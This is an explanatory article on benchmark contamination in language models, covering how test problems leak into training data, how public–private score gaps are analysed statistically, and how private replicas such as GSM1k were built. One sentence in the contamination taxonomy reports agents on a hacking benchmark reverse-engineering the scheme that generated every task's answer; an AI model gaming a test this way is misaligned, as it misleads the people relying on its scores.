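# Reasoning or memorisation: what public and private problem sets reveal about reasoning models

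## Public problems, private problems and the ways a test can leak

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a rule for scoring. A language model's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of problems it answers correctly. GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, consists of grade-school word problems like this one: "A bakery packs rolls 12 to a tray. On Monday it fills 7 trays and sells 59 rolls. How many rolls remain?" (7 × 12 is 84, and 84 less 59 is 25.) Most benchmarks are public so that anyone can repeat a measurement. But publishing the problems, often with their answers, puts them on the internet, where developers collect text to train models. A high score may then mean that the model can solve such problems, or that these particular problems were in its training data. When test problems get into the training data, researchers call it data leakage, or contamination.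 One way to look for its effects is to compare a model's accuracy on public problems with its accuracy on similar problems that could not have been in its training data.

A test score alone does not show whether a model reasoned its way to the answers or had already seen them. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) describe two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having the answer key beforehand. An examiner could question the students, but almost nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can inspect its training data.

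Readers usually want a benchmark score to predict how a model will do on new questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Reporting a single percentage tends to blur the two. Leakage can raise benchmark accuracy without changing generalized accuracy.

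### How developers train a reasoning model, and where test problems get in

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers build one in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and the result is called a base model. Test problems get into this collection mostly by accident, through copies of benchmark files, forum threads and papers that print sample questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a blatant case in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval and then wrote out the next four test problems in order, with their reference solutions, even reproducing the original's misspelling "examble".

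In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers, which for a reasoning model are long worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose published recipe became the standard reference, started from only some thousands of these, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Benchmark problems can get into such a collection directly or through a "teacher", a stronger model that writes the training examples. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains that the teacher may have memorised the documents behind a test and pass their content on, even if the developer never shows the model being trained any test problems.

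The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks them without a human judge, and the training step makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose the bakery problem is in the training set and two of eight attempts reach the right answer, 25. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used, weights each attempt by its score minus that average, which gives +0.75 for the two right attempts and −0.25 for the six wrong ones, before a rescaling step. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose GRPO because every training prompt has an unambiguous check, so they need no separate model to estimate how good an answer is.

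Reinforcement learning uses hard problems with short, certain answers. Benchmark writers produce the same kind of problem, so it is not very surprising that some of theirs end up in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for test problems. They found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning set. Olmo's developers had run standard filters against test items and had reported a ZebraLogic score. They have since fixed the error.

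The output of one training stage can also become training data for a later one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's recipe as fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a second fine-tuning on the model's own best outputs, then more reinforcement learning. A test problem that slips into the first round of reinforcement learning could therefore return as a worked solution in the second fine-tuning. Many developers finish by training a smaller, cheaper model on the larger one's filtered reasoning, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also puts this step last in its pipeline. The leaked problem can reach the smaller model through that reasoning.

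But the effect of a leak can fade as training continues. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, planted test items near the start of a long stretch of further pre-training and found that the score inflation could shrink almost to nothing by the end. Knowing only that an item leaked therefore gives little idea of how much it helped.

### Who can read the problems

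The public set of a benchmark is the part that anyone can read, including developers. Its private set, or held-out set, contains problems that the benchmark's makers keep from developers. Keeping these problems private is harder when testing commercial models, because they run on their owners' computers and a tester has to send the questions there to get a score.

Some problem sets fall between public and private. The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests whose first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own hidden rule. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, uses the term "semi-private" for unpublished tasks that the foundation sends to companies' models. The foundation requires each company to agree not to retain the data, but it concedes that some could still leak over time. Only a few trusted parties receive the fully private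 tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. The private tasks are used for the final scores of a public competition.

Testers can also avoid sending out their questions by having developers submit their models instead. Under NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST runs the submitted models on blind data in a sequestered environment. The first tests were scheduled for summer 2026. But participation is voluntary, and the first tasks cover narrow scientific and video uses.

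### One problem, four kinds of exposure

People use "contamination" for at least four different things. If the bakery problem were part of a benchmark, they would look like this:

| What the model met in training | Example | Type in Angulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The exact test item | The bakery problem word for word, with "25" | 1, direct |
| A rephrased copy | "Seven trays hold a dozen buns each. Customers take 59. What is left?" | 1, direct |
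| The source material | A newspaper item that gave the problem's writer the figures: 84 rolls baked on Monday, 25 unsold at closing time | 2, derivative |
| Heavy practice on the type | Ten thousand problems about packing and selling eggs, pencils or tiles, none of them taken from the benchmark | 4, distributional |

Angulo and colleagues sort these cases by which remedy fails to prevent them. They count a case as direct leakage if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. Privacy would have prevented the exact item and the rephrased copy, because somebody needed the original to copy or reword it. It would not have prevented the other two, because the newspaper item was in print before the benchmark existed and the ten thousand practice problems never depended on it. On their account, then, a private test set prevents only direct leakage.

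Exact and rephrased copies belong to the same type, but exact copies are much easier for a developer to find. A common filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, looks for any 13-word run shared by a training document and a test item. The buns version of the bakery problem has no such run, so it would pass. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the published filters on pairs they had confirmed as equivalent in content. The 13-word filter removed 6.09% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.10% for MBPP, a set of beginners' programming tasks. All the filters together removed 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively. When a developer says it has removed test items from its data, this therefore mostly means that it has removed verbatim copies.

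Those pairs also show that the categories can be hard to separate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, regardless of who wrote it or why. They found at least one for every MBPP problem. But one of their examples is a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers write all the time, so keeping MBPP secret would hardly have kept it off the web. Under Angulo and colleagues' rule, that looks more like practice than a leaked copy, and they cite Spiesberger and colleagues' work under the distributional type. Figures for "soft contamination", the usual label for such duplicates, can therefore include many coincidental matches as well as reworded test items.

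A benchmark built from public records can leak through its source material. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real bugs in open-source software, and many model developers train on the repositories those bugs came from. OpenAI reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) that every frontier model it tested could reproduce either the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Keeping the selection of bugs secret would have done little to prevent this, since the fixes were already public.

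Heavy practice is the hardest of the four to judge. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has met 3 questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has met 10,000. They argue that the fourth question may still take multi-step work, while the 10,001st can come down to completing a familiar pattern. Such practice could also be called learning, as it is in schools. Angulo and colleagues allow for this, because they count exposure as contamination only relative to what the score is meant to measure. Practice is a fair way for a model to learn shop arithmetic, but ten thousand close variants of the test undermine a claim that it can cope with unfamiliar problems. They propose that testers rename the entities, change the numbers or add an irrelevant clause, and report how much accuracy changes. Some developers supply the practice on purpose, by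 generating problems that resemble a benchmark or tuning a model to its answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the slang term "benchmaxxing" for this benchmark-targeted training.

The taxonomy has two further types. In temporal contamination, a question asks the model to predict something that happened before its training cutoff, the date after which no material entered its training data, so the model can recall the outcome. In acquired contamination, the model gets the answer during the test, from the web or from a file left in the test environment. In July 2026, agents working on a hacking benchmark reverse-engineered, within hours, the scheme that generated the answer to every task, which a search of the training data would not reveal.

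Outsiders have found the scheme hard to apply. Two coders who used it independently on 29 documents reached a median agreement of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the documents seldom mention most of the types. None of the 38 documents in the wider audit addressed all five types, so readers of a published score will usually have to guess which types of leak were possible.

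### Leakage, memorisation and overfitting

Leakage means that a test problem, such as the bakery problem, was in the training data, which someone with access to the data can check. Memorisation is a way of answering in which the model produces 25 from a stored trace of the problem or its solution, without multiplying or subtracting. (Nwadike and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for near-exact reproduction of text, which would exclude a model that retains "bakery, 25" but not the wording.) Overfitting is a pattern in scores. A model that has absorbed too much detail from its training examples does well on those but, as Chollet and colleagues describe it, poorly on unseen ones.

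Any of these can occur without the others. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 32.9% on ZebraLogic even though about half the puzzles were in its training data, so it had clearly not memorised all the answers. A model can also answer from memory when the test has not leaked. One question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model that remembers a textbook definition will pick "appeal to ignorance" whether or not it has seen the question before.

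Leakage and overfitting are also less closely linked than they seem. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on copies of half a benchmark, accuracy often rose on the other half as well, and comparing the two halves would then show little. Chollet and colleagues warn that a model can overfit even a private set if its problems are too similar to the public ones. A model may also do worse on private problems merely because they are harder, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation expects higher scores on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

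People often confuse the question of whether a model benefited from having seen these particular problems with the question of whether it can reason. A model may have seen the bakery problem and gained nothing, because it could already do the sum. Another may never have seen it and still reach 25 by following a well-practised template. Nwadike and colleagues, who define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, would not count that as reasoning. Comparing public with private scores gives direct evidence on the first question. On the second, it can at most rule out one rival explanation of a good score, that the model had the answers beforehand.

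## What the difference between two scores is made of

Suppose a model correctly answers 85% of a benchmark's public problems and 78% of its private ones. Leakage could explain anywhere from none to all of this public–private gap of 7 percentage points.

A public score alone cannot show whether a model is reasoning or remembering. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) proves that a tester who sees only a model's answers to problems it may have trained on cannot, in general, estimate its accuracy on the wider population of problems. The exception is a population in which a few inputs make up most of the cases. A transit company's chatbot, for example, will get the same question about monthly passes all day, so it hardly matters whether that question was in its training data. Mathematics problems are more varied, so testers need problems the model has not seen.

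Testers want to measure the exposure effect, the part of the gap that arises because the model's training data included the public problems. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures it by comparing results on the same problems with and without exposure. Singh invented 2,048 small programming tasks whose answers nobody could work out from the question. For each model, Singh trained one copy on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, then compared the two copies on every task. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. Testers of a commercial model have no unexposed copy, so they compare scores on different problems instead, and any other difference between the two sets can also affect the gap.

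### Five parts of a gap

The gap is a sum:

gap = exposure effect + difference in difficulty + difference in answer-key and grading errors + difference in test conditions + chance

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses a coarser version of this sum for image classifiers. It separates overfitting to the old test set from all systematic differences between the old and new sets, and attributes the remainder to random sampling. Any part of the sum can be negative. A gap of zero could therefore occur when exposure raises the public score by 5 points and easier problems raise the private score by the same amount.

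It is hard to make two test sets equally difficult, even when that is the aim. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from the same website and with nearly the same instructions to annotators. They drew three versions from one pool of correctly labelled photos. The versions differed in how readily annotators had agreed that a photo showed its category. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for the version with the most agreement, and 11.8 points lower for the version meant to match the original most closely, a difference of about 14 points due to the choice of photos alone.

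Mistakes in an answer key lower the score of a model that answers correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found flawed tests in 59.4% of them. Some of the benchmark's tests rejected patches that worked, and others accepted patches that did not. Such mistakes affect the gap between public and private scores when they are more common in one set than the other. If 5% of the public answers and 1% of the private answers are wrong, a model that solves everything will score 95% and 99%, a gap of −4 points. After a leak, a model that has memorised the published key can also get credit for reproducing its mistakes.

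Test conditions can easily differ when a developer reports the public score and the benchmark's owner runs the private test. Jarmak advises holding the prompt, tools, retries and scoring procedure fixed across both sets. Jarmak cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which even formatting changes that preserved a prompt's meaning produced a median spread of 7.5 points in accuracy.

Developers who keep every change that raises the public score will gradually adapt their system to the public set, even if they never train on its problems. This can widen the gap between the public and private scores, and subtracting one from the other does not separate this effect from leakage. Benchmark-targeted training should raise both scores about equally if the two sets are alike, so its effect mostly cancels out.

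### How much a leak adds to the score

A simple model shows how large an exposure effect to expect. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of problems it can solve without having seen them. Suppose it also recalls the answers to a share *q* of the public problems, and that which answers it recalls has nothing to do with how hard the problems are. It gets all of the recalled share right. Of the remaining share, 1 − *q*, it solves a fraction *a*. Its public accuracy is therefore

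*q* + (1 − *q*)*a* = *a* + *q*(1 − *a*)

Its private accuracy is just *a*, which leaves a gap of *q*(1 − *a*).

A strong model can show almost no gap between its public and private scores even after heavy leakage, because recalling an answer raises the score only on problems the model would otherwise get wrong, and a strong model gets few wrong. If a model recalls 20% of the public answers, the gap is 14 points when its true accuracy is 30% but only 1 point when it is 95%.

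Rearranged, the formula estimates the recalled share as the gap divided by 1 − *a*. In the opening example, that is 7 divided by 22, or about 32%. The same gap therefore implies more recall in a model that solves more unseen problems. For *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) trained two small models for one pass over half of the GSM8K test problems they used, then tested them on both halves. The gaps were similar, 7.9 points for a version of Llama 2 and 9.0 for Phi-2. But Llama 2 solved only about 17% of the unseen problems and Phi-2 about 46%, so the formula gives recalled shares of roughly 10% and 17%.

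The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **Recall is independent of difficulty.** This is probably wrong in practice, since well-known easy problems may have more copies online. If the model recalls only answers it could have worked out anyway, the gap is zero. If it recalls only answers it would have missed, the gap is as large as *q* (or 1 − *a*, if that is smaller). At a true accuracy of 30% and a recalled share of 20%, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points.
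- **Recall is all or nothing.** A reasoning model might instead remember a useful first step and still have to do the rest.
- **Training on the public problems does not help with the private ones.** Spiesberger and colleagues found that it often does, in which case the private score has risen too and the gap understates what the model gained.
- **The other four parts of the sum are zero.** A recalled answer must also match the key.

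### How large a gap chance can produce

Even two equally hard sets will give somewhat different scores, because each is only a sample of the problems its makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to allow for this. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the gap between two independent scores, *p*₁ on *n*₁ problems and *p*₂ on *n*₂ problems, it is

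√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

Suppose the opening example had 500 public problems and 100 private ones. The two terms are then 0.000255 and 0.001716, and the standard error is the square root of their sum, 0.044, or 4.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2 to 16 points, so the result is compatible with both no gap and a very large one.

The private set supplies 87% of the variance, so adding public problems would hardly narrow the interval. With 500 private problems and the same scores, it would shrink to about 2 to 12 points. Even the wider interval may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars of this kind are usually too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems, and recommends other methods for small sets.

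Testers can also work out beforehand how many problems they need. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two sets of equal size, the number of problems in each is about

7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing a score of 80% from one of 75% takes about 1,100 problems per set. The next table applies the same calculation to a model that recalls 20% of the public answers.

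| True accuracy | Public accuracy | Gap | Problems needed per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 14 points | about 180 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | about 380 |
| 80% | 84% | 4 points | about 1,400 |
| 95% | 96% | 1 point | about 6,700 |

A private set of 100 problems is far too small to detect leakage reliably in most of these cases. In the opening example, a model with a true accuracy of 78% could recall half of the public answers, creating an expected gap of 11 points, and the test would still miss it about three times in ten. Finding no significant gap is therefore weak evidence against leakage unless the tester also reports how large a gap the test could have detected.

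The more models a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will show a significant difference by chance. *MathConstruct* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of olympiad-style problems, compared 12 models' scores on the original wording with their scores on a reworded version. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points higher on the original. Taken alone, that difference is statistically significant. But if none of the 12 models had memorised the problems, and each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm 46% of the time. After a correction for the 12 tests, o1-mini's difference was no longer significant.

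### Repeated runs and related problems

A reasoning model can also give different answers to the same problem each time it tries. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was still more than 1.5 points at a sampling temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness in a model's choice of words.

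Averaging over several runs reduces only this noise. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of problems and a part from the variation in answers to each problem, and repeated runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per problem cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. A test that collects ten answers to each of 100 problems still has a sample of 100 problems, and a tester who enters 1,000 in the formula will get an interval that is much too narrow.

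The 100 problems may provide fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence, because benchmark makers often write several problems from one template, and a model that can solve one version will tend to solve the others. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of variants of GSM8K problems. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points.

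A textbook correction multiplies the standard error by √[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*], where *m* is the number of problems per template and *ρ* measures how similar results are within a template. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for *ρ* and ten problems per template, the factor is 2.8. If the private set in the opening example had this structure, the interval around the 7-point gap would run from about −16 to 30. The problem is milder in some other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, where *ρ* is about 0.04 for tasks from the same software repository.

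### Subtracting a reference model's gap

More problems reduce chance but do nothing about a difference in difficulty. For that, testers can use a reference model, one that they know has not seen the public set. Any gap it shows must come from something other than exposure. Subtracting its gap from that of the model under test gives

corrected gap = (public − private, tested model) − (public − private, reference model)

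Economists call this difference-in-differences. If a clean reference model scores 70% on the public set and 66% on the private one, its gap is 4 points. Subtracting that from the 7-point gap in the opening example leaves 3 points.

The correction can matter a great deal. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of them. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases because paraphrasing had made the questions harder. Models deliberately trained on the test had a gap just as large. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the gap of a clean Llama 2 model. Across four benchmarks, the average corrected gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the original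 test questions and −1.2 for models trained only on the legitimate practice questions.

But the subtraction adds the reference model's chance error to that of the tested model. It also assumes that both models lose the same number of points on harder problems, which is often false. When Recht and colleagues tried old image classifiers on a new version of CIFAR-10, another image test, the best one lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5. Using the weakest as the reference for the best would give a corrected gap of −9.6 points, enough to hide a substantial leak.

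Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Each classifier *j* has a skill *s*, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Accuracy is then

Φ[ (*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1) ]

where Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A harder set with the same spread of difficulty moves every model the same distance down the curve. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same move costs different models different numbers of points. With a move of 0.4, for example, a model falls from 98% to 95%, from 90% to 81%, from 50% to 34%, or from 10% to 5%. A reference model near 50% would therefore hide leakage in a very strong model, while one near 10% could make a clean model at 90% look as if it had seen the test.

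This also means that the cause of smaller gaps among stronger models can't be inferred from the gaps alone. Harder private problems produce that pattern over the upper half of the scale, and the recall formula produces it too if every model recalls the same share of answers.

The obvious remedy, a reference model of similar ability, may not exist. Xiao and Cheng found that, for 9 of the 11 benchmarks they examined, all 12 models were recent enough to have seen the test. In a larger collection of 69 models, the few clean ones were old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K scores was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the results. They got a stable estimate only after choosing a benchmark from the middle of the period, so that the clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

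Another option is to compare estimated abilities instead of raw percentages, since a point of accuracy means different things at different levels. *GIM* (2026), which presents a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, did this for 47 model configurations. Abilities on the public and private sets were correlated at about 0.97. Because the models varied widely in strength, the correlation could be high even with a few leaks, so the differences for individual models are more informative. Even at the 95th percentile, the difference between a model's public and private abilities was only about one standard error.

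### ConStat: predicting the public score from many models

Dekoninck and colleagues' method, ConStat, replaces the single reference model with a curve fitted to many models. It also defines contamination differently. A model counts as contaminated if its score on the public benchmark is significantly higher than the score predicted from its result on a similar comparison set, given how other models do on both. This definition doesn't depend on whether any test problem was in the training data.

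The method collects the scores of about 20 reference models on both sets and adds an imaginary model that guesses at random. It sorts the two lists of scores separately and pairs them by rank, so the fifth-best score on one set goes with the fifth-best on the other, even if they belong to different models. A smooth curve through these pairs converts a score on the comparison set into an expected score on the public benchmark. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the public benchmark. The model actually scores 72% there, so the estimated effect is 35 points, whereas subtracting 60 from 72 would give 12.

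ConStat measures how much of its estimate could be due to chance by repeating the calculation many times with random resamples of both the problems and the reference models. It resamples the models because a different set of 20 would have given a different curve. In simulations with clean models, a plain comparison of the two scores raised false alarms whenever the public set was slightly easier, and a correction that assumed a straight-line relationship failed when the true relationship was curved. ConStat's error rates remained reliable in both cases.

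Dekoninck and colleagues also tested the method on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained on half of each benchmark and held out the other half, which gave them a true gap to check ConStat's estimates against. With newly written problems as the comparison set, ConStat detected 98% of the contaminated models, and its estimates tracked the true gaps closely (*r*² = 0.94). The one model it missed on GSM8K had a true gap of about 6 points; ConStat estimated it at 2. Among publicly released models, it found an effect of about 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 7 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC, a set of school science questions.

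The comparison set still has to test the same thing in the same way. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with a different mathematics benchmark, MathQA, Phi-2's GSM8K score appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They suspect the difference in format was responsible. A model can write out its working on GSM8K, but in their MathQA test it had to choose an option immediately, which is a serious handicap for a small model trained to reason in steps.

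ConStat can use reference models that may be contaminated, but it measures leakage only relative to them. If all of them were trained on the test, their inflated scores become the baseline. Dekoninck and colleagues partly guard against this by testing each reference model against the others, and they removed Mistral 7B as a result. The curve is also least reliable where there are few reference models. The random guesser provides a fixed point only at the bottom, and a new model that outperforms all the references will fall outside the range the curve covers.

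Xiao and Cheng reanalysed the scores of 47 public models that Dekoninck and colleagues had released. They looked for models with a larger advantage on the original questions than their peers had, and confirmed one against both paraphrased and newly written questions in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. That count would miss leakage that all the models shared. It is also unclear how well either method works on reasoning models. Xiao and Cheng warn that reinforcement learning can hide memorisation from performance-based tests, and the deliberately contaminated models in their own check were all versions of Llama 2 7B.

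## Private replicas of public benchmarks

Many benchmarks have no private set because their makers published every problem. Anyone who wants to check such a benchmark has to write a private replica, a new, unpublished set that matches the original as closely as possible. Matching the original is the hard part, as researchers learned from image classifiers five years before the best-known attempt with language models.

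### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, computer-vision researchers had been tuning their models against the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Some of the apparent progress might have come from settings that happened to suit those particular images, so Recht and colleagues built new versions of both test sets to check. For CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from. Two graduate students on the team labelled them, as paid students had labelled the originals. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photos from Flickr and hired crowd workers to check the labels.

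Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about 1 point either way, so the rest of the drop comes from overfitting to the old images or a difference between the two sets.

Comparing a decade's worth of models can distinguish these two explanations, though testing a single model can't. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if tuning had inflated their scores, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, it grew, with each extra point on the old test corresponding to about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder for the models, probably because of small differences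 in how annotators had judged them.

They acknowledge that the ranking would look just as stable if tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount. They also found that people did about as well on the new CIFAR-10 images that models most often got wrong as on the old images. Two sets can therefore be equally hard for people but not for models, so later replicas that rely on human test-takers to check difficulty may miss a difference that affects models.

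A stable ranking is enough for someone choosing between models, but not for someone who needs to know how often a model will be wrong. Talwar calls the first use benchmarking and the second evaluation, and adds that contamination is a much larger risk for language models than it was for image classifiers.

### Why careful matching can still make a replica harder

Recht and colleagues tried to match ImageNet's difficulty. They showed each photo to at least ten crowd workers, recorded the share who accepted its label, and chose new photos so that these shares followed the same distribution as in ImageNet. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this procedure made the new set harder.

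Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a photo is. Suppose an ImageNet photo and a new Flickr photo both score 75%. ImageNet's makers had already removed unclear photos, so theirs is probably clearer than 75% suggests and scored low by chance. The Flickr pool still contains many unclear photos, so the new one probably scored high by chance and is harder than the ImageNet photo. Rechecking the same scores won't reveal the problem, because the researchers chose the photos to make those scores agree.

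Engstrom and colleagues work this out in a simplified model. They describe the clarity of the Flickr photos by a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters *α* and *β*, and that of ImageNet by one with parameters *α* + 1 and *β*. If *n* workers rate each photo, the finished replica is a mixture. A share

*n* / (*n* + *α* + *β*)

of it follows the ImageNet distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With *α* = *β* = 2, ten workers per photo give a replica that is 29% unfiltered. Forty workers bring this down to 9%.

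They then collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new ones had scored 2 points higher in the original ratings. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The same thing can happen with mathematics problems. Suppose a team tries out candidate problems on a few test-takers and keeps those whose solve rates match the public set. If the candidates were on the whole harder or easier than the public problems, the replica will be too. Trying the finished set on new test-takers would show the difference.

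### GSM1k, a private version of GSM8K

The best-known replica of a language-model benchmark is GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI built to check scores on GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe how they made it. They hired annotators in the United States, showed them three GSM8K problems at a time, and asked for a new problem that took a given number of steps. The problems could use only the four basic operations, the answer had to be a positive whole number, and the annotators could not use chatbots. One problem asks how much a street guitarist spends in a year if he breaks three strings a week and each costs $3 to replace. (The answer is $468.)

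Other annotators then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after this step and 1,375 after a final audit. These had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and language models make more mistakes with larger numbers, so the team discarded another 170 to make the answer sizes similar. That left 1,205 problems, at a total cost of around $180,000.

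The size of an answer is known exactly, so selecting problems by it doesn't cause the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found. The number of steps is less exact. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for GSM8K by counting the calculator tags in the published solutions, not all of which use the tags consistently, and they concede that more steps need not mean a harder problem. They therefore ran three checks on the finished set.

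In one test, 19 annotators who had not written any of the problems tried to pick the odd one out from four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20% on average, and usually between 17.7% and 22.3%. In another test, 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier, but with so few annotators the true difference could go either way.

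The last check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older models whose training data predates GSM8K. Each scored about the same on both sets. This is weaker evidence of equal difficulty than it seems, because the largest version of GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k. The largest gap in the study was a fall from 43.7% to 35.7%. Under the bell-curve model of difficulty from Recht and colleagues, an increase in difficulty large enough to cause that fall would lower GPT-2's score only from 0.9% to about 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

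Strong models are more informative here. The same increase in difficulty would lower GPT-4's score from 91.1% to about 87%, but it scored 92.3% on GSM1k. So GSM1k does not seem harder in general, though it could be harder in a way that affects only weaker models.

### What the models scored on GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models in 2024. Before each question, the model saw five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, and a program took the last number in its reply as the answer. They also repeated the test with a second prompt, which used worked examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format. A selection of the results, in percent and percentage points:

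| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

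With the standard prompt, 52 of the 63 models did better on GSM8K than on the private replica, but the median gap was only 1.7 points. The maximum gap of 8 points is a revised figure. A summary by Zhang and colleagues on Scale AI's website still gives the earlier figure of drops of up to 13%.

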